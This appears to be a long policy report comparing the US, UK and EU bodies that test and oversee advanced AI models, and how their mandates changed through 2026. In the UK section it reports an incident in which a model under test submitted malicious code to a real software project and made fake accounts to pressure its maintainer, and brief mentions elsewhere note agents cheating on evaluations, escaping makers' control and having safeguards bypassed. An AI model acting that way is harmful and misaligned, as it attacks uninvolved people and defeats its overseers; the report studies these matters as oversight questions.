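- If events that help one goal usually hurt the other, splitting is typically better. The agency will seldom achieve both goals, so a mistake about priorities is costly.
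- If events affect the goals independently, the ability to move staff is most valuable, but ambiguity can also do the most damage. Either structure may be better.
- If events usually help or hurt both goals together, ambiguity does less harm, because the goals tend to succeed or fail together. There is also less to gain from moving staff.

A higher oil price raises revenue, but it also leads to more drilling and more chances of a spill. This favours separating royalties from safety, which Interior largely did within the MMS in 1982. The case for separating leasing from safety is less clear, because a drilling boom strains the inspectors but both offices need the same knowledge of the seabed and the wells.

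The model also assumes that the agency tries to do what the politician wants. This fits Carrigan's view that the MMS was following political demand, but it means the model identifies the best structure for the politician, who may care less about accidents than the public does. If the politician puts little value on preventing spills, a combined agency that neglects safety is doing what the politician wants.

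## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government tests advanced AI models in a small office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office opened as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Unlike the nuclear and aviation regulators, the office licenses nothing and cannot order a company to do anything. Its influence comes from its findings, so it depends heavily on who can read them.

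### An institute without a statute

NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. This mandate is promotional, though milder than the AEC's. NIST helps industry mainly by measuring things accurately, which is as useful for checking safety as for selling products.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), to be housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was an obvious host because it had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January and already worked with AI companies. Commerce asked AISI to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers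 a place to study emerging risks. Creating AISI was an example of layering, because Commerce added a safety function to NIST without changing NIST's promotional mission.

Congress never gave the institute its own statute, but it let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in the 2024 budget. That is very little for this kind of work. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, it would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

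The institute also had no power to demand access to models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies signed voluntarily. Late that year AISI and its British counterpart jointly published test results for a new model from each company, so at that time the US government was making its findings about American models public.

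A commerce secretary could rewrite the institute's mission with a press release, and no committee or court had an obvious way to block the change. Officials also had wide discretion over what to test and what to publish. Mahoney and Thelen's grid predicts conversion under these conditions.

### The new mission of June 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and AISI's first director left the next month. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. CIO Dive quotes him as saying "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre would focus more on commercial AI's potential while still evaluating systems' safety and vulnerabilities.

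The centre's current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the one Commerce issued that June. It differs from the institute's earlier work as follows:

| Task | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
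| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Yes, and the centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in government |
| Standards | For safety, security and testing | For security, with the aim of US "dominance" of international standards |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a separate task | Their capabilities, adoption, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
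| Work with other countries | Cooperation among AI safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

This was conversion, because the office, its host, its funding and its agreements carried on while Commerce gave them new purposes. The last row is the most openly promotional because it has a testing laboratory arguing against foreign rules on the products it tests.

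Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the focus had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The testing work did survive, as MacKenzie's reading suggests, but it now serves the purposes Carvao described.

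The phrase "demonstrable risks" may matter more than the change of name. Testers can already demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape its developer's control, which was one of the worries behind the original institute. The list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples. Staff could therefore still study loss of control, and the centre's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, but nothing on the list requires this work.

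### Two directors and three new agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, but dropped Burns within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being hired, but the Associated Press later wrote that the department had fired Burns. The replacement was Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk.

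On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers hand over models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got around them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

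The three new agreements were an example of layering. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI plan, which took the conversion of 2025 a step further. NIST did not say in the announcement which terms had changed.

These agreements are evidence that the safety work was growing under the new mission. A company takes a risk when it gives the government an unprotected version of an unreleased model, and a centre that existed only to advertise American AI would have little use for that version.

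### The June 2026 executive order

That spring Anthropic held back the full release of Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software, and first gave it to a limited group of organisations so that they could fix the flaws. Partly in response, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for testing models' hacking abilities:

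1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests within 60 days.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
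4. The government and the developers together select the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

Under the order, this section cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

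The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, when they design the procedure, but the NSA does not have to consult the director about which models to cover. This was layering, since Trump added a second, classified testing system alongside the centre's own and left the centre's agreements in force. The second system could still weaken the centre, because developers have limited patience for duplicate tests. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so biological and chemical testing stayed on the centre's list, with no competing system.

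Supporters of separation should like moving cyber tests from an agency that promotes technology to the NSA, which has no duty to help AI companies grow. But the NSA has its own conflict of interest, because it both defends American networks and exploits software flaws to spy on foreign ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

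The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the lead agencies could do the job. CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but not about AI in general. The center also pointed out that a developer who still disagreed with the government after 30 days could apparently release the model anyway, though at some legal and financial risk.

### The halt to public reports

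A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, amid worry that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing and share results within the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

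The halt was another conversion, because the centre ran the same kinds of tests under the same agreements but its results now went mainly to other officials.

Some reports still came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page document dated 8 July, judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time of its release. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model about six months older, and its safeguards and security mixed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July and covered another Chinese model. It included results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

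Both reports published after the June instruction were about Chinese models. So were CAISI's most prominent earlier reports, including its evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. The instruction seems to have reinforced CAISI's existing practice of publishing about foreign models and saying little about American ones.

People who wanted more promotion also criticised the halt. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. His argument shows that publication is compatible with promotion, at least when the unflattering results concern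 a competitor.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and that the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, but the centre still had no permanent director in November. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has less time to defend the centre's staff in a dispute with the White House.

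### The voluntary framework of August

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the testing framework that the June order required. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that AI agents acting outside their makers' control had broken into real companies weeks earlier. Even so, the framework covers only cyber tests, and companies can decline to take part.

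Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the framework document, the measures testers would use, or when companies would start. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to hide the general procedure, such as who runs the tests or what happens after a bad result.

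The framework continued the layering that the June order had begun. The centre's formal tasks stayed the same, but the government's most urgent AI testing was now assigned elsewhere. That month members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

### From artificial to super intelligence

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) was last updated the next day, though it still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

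CAISI then became CAISSI. The June 2025 renaming had brought a new mission, but this one left the task list almost unchanged apart from replacing "AI" with "SI". None of the four modes of change really applies, because the rules and their use both stayed the same. The new name puts "advancing innovation" ahead of "standards", but this is weak evidence of a real change because the president had ordered the whole executive branch to change its vocabulary.

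The voluntary safety accord under which Trump asked the leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" mattered more. This was layering, because the companies made new promises alongside their existing testing agreements with the centre. By early November the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping the promises. The accord has no public supervisor, whereas the SEC supervises FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The centre would have been a natural candidate to supervise the accord.

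On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with industry and public groups. The force added a layer above the agencies, and its remit covers both promotion and safety. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents the policy as a race that America intends to win.

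### Informal reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is weaker evidence than the published orders because it relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If the story is right, this was conversion, because the centre formally stayed in NIST while its staff began answering to that office.

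The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress had set that amount as a ceiling in 2024, when the centre was starting out and had agreements with two developers instead of five. Since then, models had become far more capable, and many now worked as agents that act on their own. The budget did not keep up with these changes, which is a case of drift. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is evidence that people knew about the gap. The centre has also lost staff, but the published figures do not show how many people it employs or how many test models.

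### Three readings of the same record

Critics can make a good case that the centre's safety mandate has been absorbed into promoting American technology. Since 2025 the centre has had to measure America's position in a technological race, promote American standards and oppose foreign regulation. It has published awkward findings about Chinese models, while those about American models have mostly stayed inside the government. A safety office that reported only on foreign competitors would be helping to market its own country's products, even if each report was honest. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might also alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

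Some of the evidence does not fit the claim that an agency promoting technology absorbed the centre's safety mandate. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks continued, and the number of developers under agreement with the centre more than doubled. The pressure to stop publishing came from security officials, not from NIST or the trade side of the Commerce Department. The Brennan Center recounts that in June 2026 another part of Commerce, its export-control bureau, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most advanced models. Such a harsh step against a leading American company is hard to describe as promotion. Capture by the industry fits even less well, because OpenAI wanted a stronger centre. A company might prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a compulsory one, but that would give it no reason to want the tester to stop publishing.

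Another view is that an elected government exercised its right to change priorities. Biden's administration created the institute without a statute, and Trump's was free to redirect it in the same way. Studying Chinese models for backdoors is a real safety task that the old institute had not made a priority. This argument establishes that the changes were legitimate, but lawful changes can still produce absorption. It also depends on voters being able to judge the results, which is difficult when the reports and the testing framework are secret.

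Some people thought the centre could gain from being closer to the president. NIST has little part in the most important decisions, and the June order showed how easily the White House could design a testing system without giving the centre a role. Staff with direct access to the president's advisers might get a warning heard in time to delay a dangerous release, and the centre might also get more money. By November there was little sign of either benefit, with the budget unchanged and the director's post still open, but the arrangement was only weeks old.

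All three readings may be partly right. The centre's position is closer to that of the NRC after *Trump v. Slaughter* than to that of the AEC's safety advisers, because the pressure to serve wider policy aims comes from the president. The AEC's commissioners overrode their advisers, but NIST did not override the centre in this way, since NIST itself lost influence over AI testing during 2026. Bills that would establish the centre in law could limit the president's pressure but would not remove it.

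### Evidence that could separate them

The readings lead to different expectations about documents that the government already has or will soon produce:

| Evidence | If the centre is being absorbed | If priorities have changed lawfully and openly | If the centre is gaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models already on sale | It publishes on Chinese models and withholds reports on American ones | It applies one rule to both, removing dangerous details | The White House acts on its findings or releases them |
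| Findings that would embarrass an American company | Officials delay or soften them | The staff's conclusions stand, even if some are classified | They delay or change a release |
| Budget and staff | Growth goes to comparisons with rivals and to standards work | Spending matches the published task list, including biology | The total rises well above $10 million |
| Line of reporting | White House staff edit conclusions without a record | A public document sets out who decides what | A permanent director has regular access to senior officials |

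The most useful comparison is between models already on sale. If security explained the secrecy, officials would withhold reports according to their subject, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills would be as sensitive for a Chinese model as for an American one. Yet the centre published its Kimi K3 assessment, which was about hacking. Security is a plausible reason to treat unreleased American models differently, because a report on one would give foreign governments new information, whereas a Chinese developer already knows what its own model can do. This reason is much weaker for American models that anyone with a credit card can use, because foreign governments can test those themselves.

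Without exposing any secret methods, Congress could ask for a list of the centre's evaluations that gives the model, its country of origin, the subject, the dates of the draft and final reports, and the official who decided whether to publish. With more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, the list would be long enough to show whether publication depends on how dangerous the findings are or on the developer's nationality.

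## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Britain and the European Union, like the United States, put their main AI safety work inside bodies that also promote AI. The UK AI Security Institute tests models in depth but has no legal powers. The EU AI Office can seek large fines against AI companies under a law that the European Commission cannot change alone. If placing a safety mandate inside a body that promotes AI were enough to cause its absorption, both the Institute and the Office should show it by now.

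### A safety institute in a growth department

In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million to help the country build and adopt safe AI. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November around its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

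The taskforce started with a dual mandate, but within seven months ministers made testing advanced models its main job. This conversion in favour of safety happened inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose purpose was to grow the technology sector. Some officials thought the shift had gone too far. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that they wished the government could "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation".

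The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded the institute generously. In 2024 the institute had dozens of researchers, while Araujo and colleagues put its US counterpart at around a dozen staff. By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. DSIT's growth plans were much larger. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed to expand public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030, though it also recommended continued support for the institute.

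### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 DSIT renamed the body the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports DSIT's explanation that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The stated remit changed as follows:

| Subject | From November 2023 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | To limit surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI | To understand serious AI risks that affect security |
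| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Crime | Not a separate task | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with the Home Office |
| Bias and other effects on society | Yes | Bias dropped |
| Loss of human control over AI | Yes | Still part of its research |

This was another conversion, because ministers gave the same staff a narrower purpose without changing any law. Part of the change looks like absorption. DSIT wanted to spread ordinary AI use, which carries the risk of biased decisions about jobs or benefits. On the day of the change, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

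Diplomacy explains the change equally well. Days before it, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI, and dropping bias from the institute's work suited a US administration that disliked the subject. The institute also kept its research on the most alarming risks. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which an office that existed to reassure investors would be unlikely to do.

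### A new host in July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that science went to the business department, digital services to the culture department and AI to the centre of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector.

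The move took the institute out of a department that promoted the technology industry, but the work of promoting AI moved to the centre of government too. A new AI Taskforce there has the job of unlocking AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", and it and the institute both now answer to the prime minister.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found experts divided about the changes. Several departments now share AI policy, and it was unclear how much the minister for AI would oversee from day to day. This could weaken the promotion of AI as much as work on safety. It matters more for the institute that a new prime minister could change its host in a week without asking Parliament to amend any law.

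### Findings about American models

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April that the institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May the institute published an estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan told Parliament in September that the newest models were well above that trend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

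In July 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the institute was testing with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

It went further in an October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less.

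This is good evidence against absorption, because the report embarrassed a company the government had courted and drew attention to the institute's own mistake. Still, the institute was investigating itself. In aviation, an independent board would have investigated, and it might have been more critical of the decision to leave the internet connected.

Britain can also publish bad news about American models more easily than the United States can. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so a critical report rarely hurts a British company. Critical reports may even help British business. The committee hopes that the country can become a leading exporter of AI assurance (services that check whether AI systems are safe), and foreign buyers would have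 little use for a tester that gave every system a good report.

The institute's directors gave its bleakest warning in a late November letter to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

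No growth department would choose the letter's message to attract investment. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, on the day he called for an international agreement on AI safety. The letter therefore supported what the Prime Minister already wanted to say. A critical report published against a minister's wishes would be more revealing, but no statute gives the institute the right to publish one.

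In the same announcement, the government did promise another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Because the sum covers all of these, the institute's share is unclear.

### No power to stop a release

The institute depends on companies' consent. In 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had failed to get access to some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access has since improved, but companies can still ignore the institute's findings.

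Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a peer said the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch. According to the peer, these included weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. The exchange shows that the decision to release was Anthropic's, but it doesn't establish how serious the weaknesses were or whether Anthropic fixed some of them before the release.

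In the King's Speech of July 2024, the newly elected Labour government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. It also told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By July 2025 ministers sounded less keen. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), then the minister responsible for AI, replied in *AI Security Institute* that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them.

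A member of Parliament asked the harder question of how the government could delay or prohibit a model that the institute judged to pose a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a similar answer in January, pointing to laws that cover particular sectors. Such laws may help once somebody uses a model, but they are a poor substitute for a power to delay its release.

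On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for much more, including an AI Bill, a single independent statutory regulator with power to punish wrongdoing, and a requirement that high-risk systems be approved before release (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee also wants to prohibit very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm, including by escaping human control (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the government's approach as focused on growth, but credits ministers with steps to reduce national security risks.

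The government's formal answer was due by 14 November. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complains that none had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without commitments.

Ministers commented on the subject elsewhere. In a September letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a British bill. The business committee had meanwhile published its own list of ten gaps, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release.

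The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may show more to a tester that cannot punish them. This is a reason to keep testers and enforcers apart, but not to leave the government without an enforcer.

The institute's lack of power also makes absorption harder to detect. A safety office that bans a product has to disappoint somebody, whereas the institute can publish a critical finding and the release can still go ahead. DSIT may have tolerated the institute's candour partly because it caused the department so little trouble.

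Industry capture is a separate risk. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 while chairing a public research agency. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest. The case did not directly involve the institute, but few people understand advanced AI, and many of them move between the government and the companies.

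### The AI Office's two jobs

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, created its AI Office in January 2024 within DG CONNECT, its directorate-general for digital policy. DG CONNECT also funds AI research and helps finance large computing centres. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission set out to make Europe a global leader in AI.

The EU AI Office is part of a body that promotes technology, and its own mandate includes both overseeing and promoting AI. It began with five units. One handles regulation and compliance, and another AI safety, including tests of advanced models. The other three support research and robotics, encourage innovation, and develop uses of AI for public benefit. A single director is responsible for all five.

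Araujo and colleagues list €46.5 million in setup funding for the EU AI Office. By 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff there, but this included the people who promote AI, so fewer were available to check models. The UK AI Security Institute had roughly as many technical specialists as the Office had staff, but it had no rules to enforce.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and regulates general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks) separately from the products built on them. Since 2 August 2025 developers have had to document new models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

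The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

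For the first year the Commission could not punish a company that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now take four steps on the Commission's behalf:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may include source code.
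3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit would be €900 million.

A panel of independent scientists can also alert the EU AI Office to a dangerous model. This gives outsiders a formal way to prompt an investigation, which British experts lack.

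These powers were four months old in early December 2026, and the Commission is usually slow with such cases. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. DG CONNECT runs those cases too. The fine, which angered the US government, suggests that a directorate with promotional duties can still penalise a powerful company. But X is American, so fining it did not hold back a European company.

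X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people during the year when the Commission could not yet use its powers over AI models. The Commission therefore had to rely on the Digital Services Act when it opened an investigation in January 2026.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied there would be no pause. But that November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the digital omnibus, that would delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

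The Commission's main argument for the delay was that standards bodies were late with the detailed technical standards companies were meant to follow, and several countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Critics answered that the delay rewarded those who had been slow and left people unprotected while employers and public bodies kept buying AI systems.

The Commission wanted the rules to start once it decided that the standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead:

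| Subject | Original Act | May 2026 agreement | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Ordinary amendment |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Ordinary amendment |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | Ban | Layering |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No delay | None |

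The agreement also made the AI Office the main supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules, but the negotiators kept it.

The delays are best described as ordinary amendment rather than conversion or drift, because lawmakers changed the text openly through the normal procedure. The practical effect may still resemble drift, since high-risk systems will spread for 16 more months before the rules apply to them.

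The omnibus is mixed evidence of absorption. The directorate that enforces the Act helped weaken it for the sake of competitiveness, as one would expect from a body that also promotes technology. But the Commission left the duties on the most advanced models unchanged and asked for more supervisory work. Its first plan would also have given it discretion over when the high-risk rules began, but lawmakers removed that discretion.

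### Vetoes and discretion in London and Brussels

The two bodies differ most in who can change their work and how much room their officials have:

| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement | The Commission can demand it |
| Strongest sanction | Criticism | Withdrawal of a model, and fines |
| Who can change its remit | The prime minister or a minister | Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal |
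| Discretion | Very wide | Wide on risks and enforcement, narrow on dates and fines |
| Expected mode of change | Conversion | Drift where discretion is wide, layering where it is narrow |

Mahoney and Thelen's grid therefore suggests that the EU's powers will last longer than the British institute's remit, but will gradually lose their effect if officials neglect them.

The threshold for systemic risk is an obvious place for this to happen. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to train an equally capable model. After two years, a model that once needed 10^25 calculations would need about 10^24 and would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model individually, so if it did neither, it would be choosing to leave capable models out.

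The law also protects the Commission's powers better than it protects the staff who use them. The Commission can reorganise the AI Office internally, so it could move people from the safety unit to the innovation units without amending the Act. With too few testers, the Commission would keep all its legal powers but leave most of them unused.

Events so far only partly fit the theory. British ministers converted the institute twice and then moved it to another department, as one would expect where vetoes are weak. Yet it kept testing and publishing throughout, probably because successive governments found its expertise useful and its criticism did them little harm. In Brussels, the powers over general-purpose models survived, but lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act less than two years after it came into force. Strong vetoes did not prevent the delay, because most of the people who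 held them wanted it.

The Commission, which hosts the AI Office, had a further advantage because only it can formally propose a change to the Act. As Capoccia's argument about timing suggests, it can decide when the law comes up for reform, even if it can't decide the result.

Mistral may be a harder test for the AI Office than any American company. It is the EU's best-known model developer, it signed the code of practice, and it joined the request for a pause. If the AI Office found a serious fault in one of Mistral's models and made the company fix it before release, the department that houses the office and promotes the technology would have given up something it wanted. British ministers would face a similar choice between safety and promotion if the institute had a damaging report ready just before an American developer announced a large investment in the country.

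## Proposals for where AI safety oversight should sit

American politicians, companies and researchers proposed many plans for AI oversight in 2026. Congress had enacted none of them by early December, and any bill it does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Of the new arrangements, only the voluntary cyber tests led by national security officials had begun to take shape, because President Trump could create them by executive order.

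AI companies wanted more predictable oversight. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes two rounds of "improvised regulation" that summer, first of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, then of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Export controls led Anthropic to disable its best models for a time, and OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it found. The government could therefore already hold back a model. The proposals differ on who should do this and under what rules.

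### A statute for the centre in Commerce

The most modest plan keeps the US centre at NIST and establishes it in law, as OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also recommended. In February, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to do this, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, a week after its introduction.

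The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version of Obernolte's bill dated 22 June, would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 budget. That would pay for 80 specialists at $250,000 a year each, with nothing left for computing. The centre could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, still far below what leading AI companies pay. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the money insufficient but withdrew amendments that would have provided $100 million a year and lifted the cap on experts.

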